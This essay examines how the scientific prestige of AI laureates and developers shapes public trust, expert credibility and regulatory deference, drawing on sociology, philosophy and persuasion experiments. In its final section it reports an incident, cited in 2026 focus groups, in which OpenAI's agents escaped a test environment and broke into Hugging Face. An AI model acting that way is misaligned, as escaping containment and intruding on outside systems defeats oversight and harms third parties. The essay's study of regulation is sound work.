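# How the scientific prestige of AI leaders affects public trust and regulation

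## Who holds scientific prestige in AI, and what deference to developers means

Scientific prestige is the standing that a person or organisation gains from recognised scientific achievement, such as a major prize or a landmark result. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few researchers hold a great deal of it. Several of them run, or used to work for, the companies that governments are trying to regulate, and several have spoken for or against particular laws. Voters and officials who cannot judge the technology themselves may rely on these researchers' reputations. That could make the rules stricter if the famous scientists ask for it, or leave more decisions with the companies if officials conclude that such accomplished people can judge their own inventions. No single study follows the whole path from a prize to a law, so the available evidence covers separate parts of it.

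### The awards

The A.M. Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, is a $1 million prize from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. In March 2019 ACM gave the 2018 award to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks (ACM, 2019). A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections; a deep one has many layers. In 1986 Hinton and two co-authors showed that a method called backpropagation lets such a network form its own internal representation of data. LeCun developed the convolutional networks that are now standard in computer vision, and Bengio introduced a way to represent word meanings as long lists of numbers, which later translation and question-answering systems adopted. By ACM's account, the three belonged to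 a small group that stayed with neural networks in the early 2000s, when much of the field was sceptical.

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University. Hopfield had invented a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. It updates its units step by step, lowering its "energy", a quantity from the physics of magnetic materials, until it settles on the stored pattern most like the damaged one. Hinton built on this to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns the characteristic features of a kind of data and can produce new examples.

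A day later the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave half of the chemistry prize to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs proteins that do not exist in nature. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers had been attempting this since the 1970s. Hassabis and Jumper presented their model in 2020 and won the Nobel four years later, whereas many discoveries wait decades, as Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* pointed out.

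The latest science Nobels and Turing Award went to work outside AI. The 2026 science Nobels honoured light-controlled switches for nerve cells, the detection of neutrinos from distant space, and the chemistry of mirror-image molecules, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Nobel Prizes Honor Pioneering Scientific Achievements* (2026). The most recent Turing Award went to two founders of quantum information science, according to Banks's *Quantum physicists Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard win $1m Turing Award* (2026). There are therefore very few people in whom to study how a science Nobel affects an AI researcher's influence, and all five of the 2024 winners received the news within two days of each other.

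None of these awards honoured a judgement about risk or law. The Academy chose Hinton and Hopfield for "discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning", and it mentioned no danger from AI in either of its 2024 announcements. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, nevertheless argued in *Nobel Prizes and AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the prizes to Hassabis and Hinton, taken with that year's economics prize to Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues, amounted to a message about AI's promise, its perils and the institutions it needs. The inference is weak, since separate committees handle physics and chemistry, but it shows how a scientific honour can become a political argument within weeks, in this case an argument for accountability.

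### Where the prize-winners stand

A prize-winner who talks about AI policy may run or work for a developer, may have left one, or may speak from a university or non-profit organisation. People in all three positions can have equally good scientific records, but they differ in how much information they can access and what they stand to gain.

When Hassabis won the Nobel Prize, he was chief executive of DeepMind, which he had co-founded and which Google bought in 2014. In ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*, he said he wanted to recreate an industrial lab like Bell Labs, and credited Google with the patience and support this takes. Few people know better what frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) can do, but he also has an obvious interest in what the law requires of Google.

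Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, particularly the chance that people lose control of machines smarter than themselves. A warning like this is stronger evidence than a self-serving claim, because the speaker stands to lose something if people believe it. Hinton probably risked little, though. He had joined Google late in his career, he was in his mid-seventies when he left, and the parting was friendly enough that he celebrated his Nobel at Google's headquarters. ABC News noted that he stops short of criticising the company. He was harsher about its rival OpenAI. On the day of the prize, he told a press conference that he was proud one of his students had fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, whom he accused of caring more about profit than safety.

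Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. In 2019, ACM listed him as a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, an AI institute it described as an independent non-profit. Audiences can easily see his distance from the developers, but that distance also means he has less direct knowledge than Hassabis of what a company has built and not yet released.

Some leading AI scientists change employers, and some hold academic and company posts at the same time. In 2019 Hinton was a vice-president of Google and an emeritus professor in Toronto, while LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and is executive chairman of a new company, AMI, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Calling him "formerly of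 Meta" is therefore accurate but tells readers little about his independence, because he still has an interest in an AI company. Jumper announced in June 2026 that he would move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and both companies confirmed this to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton also shows how little a prize can settle. They won the same award for closely related work, and LeCun once worked under Hinton's supervision. Yet Hinton fears that AI could escape human control, while LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). A legislator who decides to trust the Turing laureates still has to choose between them on some ground other than the award.

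### The prestige of a company

Nobel Prizes in the sciences go to people, so the Academy honoured Hassabis and Jumper, not DeepMind. But a company can earn prestige of its own through results that outsiders recognise as first-rate, as AI developers did with AlphaFold2 and, in 2026, with proofs in mathematics.

A company's prestige differs from a scientist's, which moves with the scientist. Jumper can take his Nobel to Anthropic, and Hinton could leave Google and use his reputation to ask for regulation. The company keeps its computers, data, models and commercial interests. The Columbia computer scientist Jeannette Wing told ABC News that very few firms own enough computing power to produce results like these. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania, who sits on the committee that picks the Turing laureates, added that even a fairly modest AI system needs far more resources than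 a typical research university has.

The effect of a company's prestige is hard to isolate because the company also controls computing resources. Suppose a ministry accepts a developer's safety tests. Its officials may do so because they admire the developer's science or because they lack the computers to run their own tests. This problem is smaller with an individual scientist who controls no such resources, which is one reason to treat company and individual prestige separately.

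The prestige of AI scientists and that of the companies they work for affect each other. Google funds the Turing Award's prize money, and ACM's announcement of the 2018 award included praise for the winners from Jeff Dean, then a senior executive at Google. Hinton, one of the winners, was also a vice-president there. This doesn't imply that Google influenced the choice, but it does mean that a company can be closely associated with an honour it did not win.

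### Credibility, deference and strictness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone without checking. Credibility is narrower. It is how far an audience believes a speaker, and it depends on whether the speaker seems competent and seems honest or independent. A Nobel Prize is good evidence of competence in the work the committee examined but poor evidence of independence, on which Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio differ most. Political credibility is credibility with voters, legislators and officials on what should be done. A scientist may fully deserve to be believed about how neural networks learn but have no special claim to be believed about whether a state should license them.

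Regulatory deference means that a public authority accepts a developer's standards, tests or judgement in place of its own. Governance is stricter when a public authority sets the standard, obtains its own evidence and can refuse or stop an activity. Neither term implies that a policy is good or bad. An authority with three engineers might do less harm by adopting a developer's competent test than by writing a bad one, and a strict licensing system can guard against the wrong danger. A government can also follow a scientist's advice without deferring to developers. If a parliament writes Bengio's proposals into law over developers' objections, it has relied on a prestigious scientist, but the law may still be strict.

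To judge how much a rule defers to developers, it helps to ask who sets the standard, who supplies the evidence, who checks it, and whether the authority can say no. Two invented rules illustrate these questions.

Under the Safety Plan Rule, any company that trains a very large AI model must write and publish a safety plan, test the model as the plan requires, and declare each year that it has done so. The authority can fine a company that doesn't publish a plan. Under the Licence Rule, a company needs a licence to release a very large model. A public institute sets limits on dangerous capabilities and runs its own tests on the model. A separate licensing office reviews the results and can refuse or withdraw the licence.

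| Question | Safety Plan Rule | Licence Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company, in its own plan | The public institute |
| Who supplies the evidence? | The company, from its own tests | The institute, from tests on the model |
| Who checks it? | Nobody outside the company | The licensing office |
| Can the authority say no? | No; it can only fine a company for a missing plan | Yes, before release and after it |

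Most real laws will fall somewhere between these. If the Safety Plan Rule also required an outside auditor, the answer to the third question would change, but the company would still write the standard the auditor applies. The Licence Rule can also weaken without any change to the statute. Suppose the institute copies its limits from a leading developer's plan because its staff assume that such eminent scientists must have got them right. The standard would officially be the institute's, but the company would have set it in practice, and people would notice only if they checked where the limits came from.

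Regulators may defer to developers for reasons other than prestige. Regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, can result from admiration for the industry's people, but also from money or dependence on the industry's information. So when a country with many admired AI scientists adopts a deferential rule, their prestige may not be the cause.

### From a prize to a rule

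Prestige can alter a law in four steps. First, a prize or a result brings attention to a scientist or a company. Second, some of the new audience believes what it hears. Third, officials give the speaker access through a hearing, a private meeting or a seat on an advisory body. Finally, the content of a rule changes. The sequence can stop at any point. A laureate may get wide newspaper coverage without persuading readers, or sit on a committee whose report nobody uses. The sequence can also skip a step, as when a minister invites a laureate the public has never heard of.

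Different kinds of evidence bear on different links between prestige and regulation. Comparing press coverage, citations and official appearances before and after an award tests whether prizes bring attention and access. To study belief, researchers run controlled experiments in which they attribute the same message to different speakers and measure how the response changes, which is known as the source effect. These experiments isolate the effect of the speaker's name, but the participants are usually not lawmakers. Surveys measure how much people trust scientists and company leaders, but not how much of that trust comes from scientific achievement. The evidence on whether access affects the content of rules is mostly historical, drawn from nuclear physics, genomics and climate science, and from AI policy since 2023. Researchers can apply the four questions to actual rules in these cases,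 though they cannot observe what would have happened without the famous scientist. Sociological theory suggests why each link might hold but cannot by itself show that any of them does.

The dates of the AI awards suggest that influence did not simply follow from the Nobel. *Wired* magazine put Hinton and LeCun on a list of influential people in 2016, and Hinton left Google and began his public warnings the year before his Nobel. Axios observed that AI research gained wide recognition when chatbots arrived, so the public was paying attention before the Academy made its choice. Bengio shares Hinton's Turing Award and also calls for developers to be accountable, but he has no Nobel, so an AI scientist can have whatever influence he has on governments without one.

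## Theories of how scientific recognition becomes political authority

### Recognition inside science

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton called people in Bengio's position occupants of the "forty-first chair". The term refers to the French Academy, which has only forty seats and never admitted Descartes, Molière or Proust. Merton judged that Nobel committees rarely honour weak work, but the limit on winners forces them to leave out people whose achievements are equal. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, for example, never won. A Nobel is therefore strong evidence that a scientist did excellent work, but the lack of one is very little evidence that they didn't.

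Credit nevertheless tends to go to people who already have it. Merton drew on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American laureates, who said that famous scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happens mainly when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. Merton called it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more.

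Judging papers by their authors' reputations is partly sensible. By one estimate that Merton cited, a chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, so scientists needed some way to choose, and an author's past work was a fair guide. The habit does harm when readers rely on the name instead of judging the work. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often this happened.

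Merton was also writing about scientists judging other scientists. A legislator who reads no machine-learning papers needs a shortcut for judging scientists even more, but Merton offered no evidence about legislators.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1991), in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, paid more attention to power. He treated standing in science as a kind of capital that scientists accumulate and defend, and divided it into two kinds of authority. Strictly scientific authority comes from competitors who recognise that someone has solved a real problem. Social authority in scientific matters comes from an institution, usually a university or another part of the educational system. Scientific authority tends to turn into social authority over time, as a discovery earns a scientist respect and then a position they can use to resist newcomers. Rank also affects how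 people judge the science itself, so in practice nobody can cleanly separate a scientist's ability from their status.

Bourdieu argued that rank distorts judgement more when a field is less autonomous. In an earlier article, *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès de la raison* (1975), he described scientists as producers whose only customers tend to be their competitors, who are also the people best able to find fault with their work. In a less autonomous field, the people who control its institutions can exercise authority that passes for scientific. AI looks like such a field, since companies employ many of its leading researchers and own most of the computers they need. Hassabis is both a laureate and a chief executive, and a minister who agrees to meet him may not know which of these roles is the reason.

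### Why audiences believe and officials listen

The conversion Bourdieu describes happens mostly within science. Scientific recognition gives a scientist authority in a legislature only if someone outside science believes the scientist or has a use for them.

Psychologists likewise split credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, and a Macmillan textbook illustrates the idea with an experiment. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students short articles on four topics and varied only the source named at the end of each. One article discussed whether engineers could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it credited to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of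 students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy beforehand, against 1% for *Pravda*.

The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Across the four topics, trusted sources produced a net shift of opinion towards the article in 23.0% of cases, and distrusted sources in 6.6%. On the submarine topic, the figures were 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. Students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had disappeared, and the net shift was roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

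This is weaker evidence for the power of prestige than it looks. Oppenheimer differed from *Pravda* in expertise, perceived honesty and nationality, but the students rated only trustworthiness. No group read an article without a source, so the experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. Hovland and Weiss attributed most of the difference to rejection of the distrusted source. A physicist was also well placed to judge whether a nuclear submarine would work. Later experiments separate these influences better.

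Officials may want a famous scientist as an adviser even if the scientist hasn't persuaded them of anything, because eminent advisers can help supply a plausible scientific rationale for a rule. Jasanoff (2021), in *Back from the Brink*, recounts how a wave of American health, safety and environmental laws gave agencies the job of interpreting evidence on hazards such as radiation and chemicals in food. The agencies turned to a growing body of scientific advisers, the "fifth branch" of government that gave her book *The Fifth Branch* its title. During rule-making, companies, campaigners and rival scientists expose the weak points in each scientific claim. Jasanoff argues that the regulator must then rebuild a plausible scientific rationale if people are to accept the final rule as legitimate.

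In her own summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff adds that no fixed boundary separates science from policy, because advisers and officials draw it as they work. In a hypothetical case, a committee of engineers reports both how often an AI model gives usable instructions for making a poison, which is a technical question, and how often is too often, which is a political one. If everyone calls the report technical, few people will notice that the engineers have made a political decision. The sociologist Gil Eyal regards some of this mixing as unavoidable, since liberal democracies rely on expertise to make decisions legitimate.

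On Jasanoff's account, a minister may choose a policy first and then look for a laureate to endorse it. In that case, the laureate's presence on the platform is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

### What a prize is evidence of

Someone who can't judge the science still has to decide whom to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could justifiably believe one of two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

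1. the arguments that each expert gives, and their replies to each other
2. how many other experts agree with each
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their past track records

A scientific prize shows that other experts think highly of the winner, so it can't settle a dispute between people who have won the same one, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award.

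Novices struggle to judge experts' arguments because only an expert can check many of the premises. Goldman thought a novice could still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does. Quick, polished replies are poor evidence of expertise, since a debater can rehearse them. Goldman also argued that counting the experts on each side can mislead, because a guru with a thousand obedient followers has supplied only one opinion. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that this argument rests on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general, so the number of experts on each side may deserve more weight than Goldman allowed.

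Track records would be the most useful evidence, but nobody has a record of predicting an AI catastrophe of the kind Hinton fears, because none has happened. The best substitute is a record of nearer-term forecasts, such as when models would gain a particular ability or whether a safeguard would hold. The remaining evidence is the prize-winners' interests, which differ a great deal and which an outsider can often look up.

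*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophical reply to Goldman, argues for giving up on the problem. Voters can't easily do so, but government regulators can hire engineers and run tests, an option Goldman deliberately set aside by requiring his novice to remain a novice.

A credential also covers only a particular subject. The chemist Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later promoted very large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and serious diseases, and continued after medical researchers found that the doses did not have the effects he described. Companies that sold the vitamins funded his promotion of them. Pauling is the first example in Ballantyne (2018), *Epistemic Trespassing*, which defines trespassers as experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. Ballantyne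 argues that expertise requires enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from several fields, and an expert in only one of those fields should be less confident about the answer.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser, an expert who judges questions outside their own field, might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, that the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter, or that the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks all three rarely succeed, though skills do sometimes transfer. In one experiment, boys at a Cincinnati school shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters changed the depth. But the task stayed almost the same, and training neural networks has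 much less in common with drafting a licensing law.

Levy and Varley take a more lenient view in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that relevant skills and evidence excuse trespassing more often than most philosophers admit, provided the trespasser also knows whom to defer to and how. By that standard, a laureate who asks lawyers and economists how a licence would work, and changes the proposal in response, deserves more trust than one who relies on physics or computer science alone.

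The AI research that won Nobel Prizes is relevant to AI risk, because someone who understands how networks learn can spot confused claims about what they might do. But a forecast that people will lose control of AI also depends on how companies compete and what governments permit, and a good law depends on what inspectors can verify and what courts will enforce.

The best reply on behalf of the developers is that people who build a system know ways it can fail that outsiders would miss. An engineer may know, for example, that a model's safeguards break down in a rarely used language, which a lawyer writing a test might not think to check. This knowledge is valuable, but it comes from working on the system, not from winning a scientific prize. A junior engineer at the company may know more about its newest model than a laureate who left years ago. The knowledge is also useful mainly as evidence.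 A regulator can require developers to report every failure they know of and still decide for itself how many are acceptable.

### Three routes to capture

Regulators who need that evidence can also be influenced by the people who hold it. In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their benefit. His name is now attached to the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article that he never used the phrase. According to an otherwise admiring retrospective in ProMarket, he overclaimed by presenting capture as the general rule.

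Regulatory capture can happen because officials expect campaign money or a well-paid job from the industry they oversee, or because they depend on it for information. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, studied financial regulation in *Corrupt or Collaborative*. It observed that firms know more than their regulators, who must therefore work closely with them, and found it hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

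In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2013) described a third way for firms to influence regulators, which works without bribes or a shortage of information. He argued that before the 2008 crisis, financial firms had persuaded American regulators that deregulation was in the public interest. According to ProMarket's summary of his work, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak counted intellectual status among the kinds that matter, so his account can extend to scientific prestige. An official with a doctorate in computer science may also see a Turing laureate as the best of her own profession, in which case both group identity and status would incline her towards the laureate's views.

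Cultural capture is hard to demonstrate. Announcing the chapter in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak said the hard part had been distinguishing it from ideology, since a regulator may simply believe in light regulation. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. An official's admiring remark is therefore poor evidence of capture. Better evidence would come from comparing developers who are equally rich and well informed but differ in scientific standing, or from checking whether an agency still defers after building its own laboratory.

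### What each theory predicts

Only capture theories predict that rules will favour industry. The others imply that a recognised scientist has more influence, whatever policies they support.

| Theory | Prediction about deference | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew effect (Merton) | Officials listen to laureates more than to equally accomplished scientists without the prize | Scientists have the same influence before and after a prize |
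| Scientific capital (Bourdieu) | Executives pass more easily for scientific authorities in fields where companies control posts and equipment | Executives have as much scientific authority in fields that companies don't control |
| Source credibility (Hovland and Weiss) | People believe an expert less if they distrust the expert's motives | Learning of a speaker's financial interest leaves belief unchanged |
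| Advice as legitimacy (Jasanoff) | Officials seek eminent advisers most when a decision is contested, whether the rule is strict or lax | Officials ignore eminence when choosing advisers, and their rules survive challenge just as well |
| Material interest | Deference follows money and job prospects, with or without scientific standing | Developers with little to offer officials receive as much deference as rich ones |
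| Dependence on information | Deference falls when an authority can run its own tests | Deference stays the same after the authority gains that ability |
| Cultural capture (Kwak) | Admired developers receive more deference than equally rich and well-informed rivals | Officials treat both alike |

Several of these theories can be true at once. For example, a ministry without a laboratory may rely on a developer's tests because it has no others, choose that developer over a rival because its officials admire the chief scientist, and cite the scientist's Nobel Prize when a newspaper asks about the choice.

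### How much a reassurance is worth

A small calculation with invented figures shows how a regulator could take both competence and interest into account. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A scientist who works for the developer would say "safe" 95% of the time if the system is safe and 70% of the time if it is dangerous, whether from honest error or loyalty to the company. An independent expert who has examined the system would say "safe" 90% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it is dangerous.

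Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of danger after a reassurance:

P(dangerous, given "safe") = (0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

Among 1,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The developer's scientist would say that 760 of the safe systems and 140 of the dangerous ones are safe. Of the 900 systems declared safe, 140, or about 16%, would be dangerous. The table applies the same method to other statements.

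| Statement | Dangerous systems that receive it | Safe systems that receive it | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's scientist says "safe" | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Independent expert says "safe" | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Developer's scientist warns of danger | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Developer's scientist warns, and warnings also serve the company | 60 | 200 | 23% |

The developer's reassurance barely changes the regulator's estimate, because a scientist in that position would probably have given it whether or not it was true. The same scientist's warning triples the estimate, because people seldom speak against their own interest without good reason. Merton relied on the same logic when he accepted the laureates' word that famous scientists get too much credit. He might have suspected their overlooked colleagues of resentment if they had made the same complaint.

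A warning is much weaker evidence if it also benefits the company. Talk of danger can advertise how powerful a product is, or build support for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In the last row, the scientist would issue a warning for 25% of safe systems instead of 5%, and a warning raises the estimate only from 20% to 23%. Reassurances from that scientist are also weaker evidence than before, lowering the estimate only to about 19%. So the regulator needs to know what the company gains from each thing the speaker might say, as well as whether the speaker works for a developer.

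Independence helps little if the outside expert can't examine the system properly. Suppose such an expert said "safe" for 80% of safe systems and 50% of dangerous ones. The reassurance would lower the estimated chance of danger only to about 14%, hardly better than the 16% after the developer's reassurance. This supports the builders' argument about inside knowledge, and it is why an independent expert needs access to the system.

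Now suppose the developer's scientist wins a Nobel Prize, and that the prize is a perfect sign of competence, so the scientist always knows whether a system is dangerous. The scientist now calls every safe system safe. But if the scientist reassures people about dangerous systems out of loyalty, the scientist still calls 70% of them safe. A regulator who hears "safe" now puts the chance of danger at about 15%, down from about 16% before the prize. If the scientist were no more competent than before but half as likely to reassure people about a dangerous system, the regulator's estimate would fall to about 8%.

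Prestige makes scientists seem more competent, often with good reason, but it does not show whether they are independent. A regulator who overlooks this difference may trust the laureate's judgment that a system is safe as much as the independent expert's, and estimate the chance of danger at 5% when it should be about 16%. If the law required outside tests for any system with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, the regulator would wrongly waive them.

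## Experiments on whether a famous name changes minds

Experiments can show how readily people rely on a speaker's name instead of checking what the speaker says. Hovland and Weiss compared a trusted speaker with a distrusted one. Later experimenters have varied how eminent the speaker is, and some have tested specialists, who should be best able to ignore eminence.

### Specialists

*Nobel and Novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers whether it should publish a paper. The team invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no author's name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

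Smith's name might have attracted friendlier volunteers, or it might have softened the judgement of people who would have volunteered anyway. Huber and colleagues separated the two effects by naming an author in some invitations and not in others, as they explain in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, a conference summary of the experiment. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, against 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody, so fame did attract volunteers. But the three rejection rates come from people whose invitation named nobody and who saw an author's name, if there was one, only on the paper's title page. Each rate is based on about 100 reports.

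As Merton acknowledged, an author's reputation is a fair guide to what to read. But a reviewer can judge the paper itself, and the editor wants a judgement that adds to what Smith's reputation already suggests. If the reviewers also rely on that reputation, the editor ends up counting it twice.

The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors. Smith had decades of admired work behind him, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the prize. The two names may also have suggested different national backgrounds as well as different ranks. Smith is a founder of experimental economics, and the journal specialises in behavioural and experimental finance, so reviewers were judging him on the subject that made him famous. A physics laureate who testifies about a licensing bill is speaking far outside the field that earned the prize.

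Javdani and Chang (2019), in *Who Said or What Said?*, tested opinions closer to policy. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements on matters such as inequality, free markets and the role of government. Everyone read the same statements in the same order, but the researchers randomly attributed each one to a mainstream economist, someone less mainstream, or nobody. Using the less mainstream name instead of the mainstream one lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Removing the name lowered agreement by more than a third of a standard deviation, and agreement fell for all 15 statements. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement by its content alone.

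The economists might reply that a respected author's endorsement is evidence, because respected authors are right more often. Javdani and Chang looked for signs that participants were using the name this way. If they were, removing it should have made them less confident in their answers, and should have mattered most to those who knew least about the topic. Participants were just as confident without the name, and it influenced specialists in the relevant field as much as everyone else. These tests are indirect, since a person can take a hint from a name without noticing any change in confidence, but they make it harder to explain the whole effect as a sensible way to save effort.

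Javdani and Chang attribute the effect of swapping names mainly to ideology and the effect of removing them mainly to authority. If they are right, an economist who agrees with a famous colleague may be deferring to the colleague's eminence or responding to a shared ideology. Either could also explain why an official with a technical background found a laureate's policy proposal persuasive.

### The public and messages about AI

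Experiments on the general public have found much smaller differences between messengers, at least when the message contains some facts. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested 2,142 Americans. One text described how AI could save energy and help monitor the environment, and another how much electricity it consumes. Each came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read neither text. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

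The favourable text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4. The messenger made almost no difference:

| Text | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a journalist delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable to AI | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger mattered for only one, the choice between an ordinary fridge and one with AI. With that many comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

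The contrast between messengers was mild, however. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions carried some scientific authority, and the scientist was not famous. The experiment also provides weaker evidence about regulation than about beliefs. The unfavourable text raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on another 200-point scale. The published figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way when two of the groups are compared, so a scientist could have influenced support for regulation considerably more than a journalist without Brodeur and colleagues detecting it.

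Source labels also made little difference in a test of AI-written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, and others that a human policy expert had. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

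Named experts can still influence public opinion. Sievertsen and Smith (2024), in *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?*, showed 3,027 Americans ten statements about economic policy. Each statement appeared with the opinion, name, employer and photograph of one professor from a leading university. People who saw an economist agree with a statement were more likely to agree themselves than people who saw a different economist disagree with it. Women were about 20% more persuasive than men who held the same opinion, though the pattern was reversed among older and Republican respondents.

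One of the ten statements predicted that AI would substantially raise economic growth. Every economist shown beside it either agreed or was uncertain. Among respondents with a definite view, 66% agreed, compared with 48% in an earlier survey of 100 people who saw no expert. That comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier group was small and people were not randomly assigned to it. The main result is more reliable. It shows that a distinguished economist's opinion has an effect, but because every professor in the experiment was eminent, it doesn't show whether an obscure economist's opinion would have had the same effect.

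These participants saw a verdict with no argument for it. Sievertsen and Smith's respondents had little to go on except the expert, whereas Brodeur and colleagues' respondents had facts about electricity use. That may explain why the source mattered more in Sievertsen and Smith's experiment, although the finance reviewers had a whole paper to read and still responded to the name.

### News of an AI breakthrough

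A company's scientific prestige comes from its results, so a related question is whether hearing about an impressive result makes people more trusting. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which 1,491 Americans read short news texts about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, including GPT-4 and a program that detects cervical cancer from images, and the other half read about advances in the same areas that did not involve AI.

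Participants trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships, where the AI text described chatbots such as Replika that people treat as romantic partners. Differences in excitement best explained the gap in medicine, while differences in fear best explained it in linguistics.

This is some evidence against the idea that any striking AI result easily earns trust. But every group read some news, so reading about the cancer program might have raised trust in AI and still left it below trust in other medical research. The paired texts also described quite different discoveries, and perhaps people would distrust a chatbot lover however its makers had built it. Finally, Nikolova and Angrisani measured trust in the advances themselves, and someone may trust a cancer test without wanting its developer to write the safety rules.

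### Company heads and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script, in July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that develop AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

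For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a real incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

These were focus groups, and Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script for the August round, adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction and dropping a weak argument about AI making people stupid. Any of these changes could have helped. Musk, Altman and Amodei are company heads, so the July result shows little about how conservatives would receive a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

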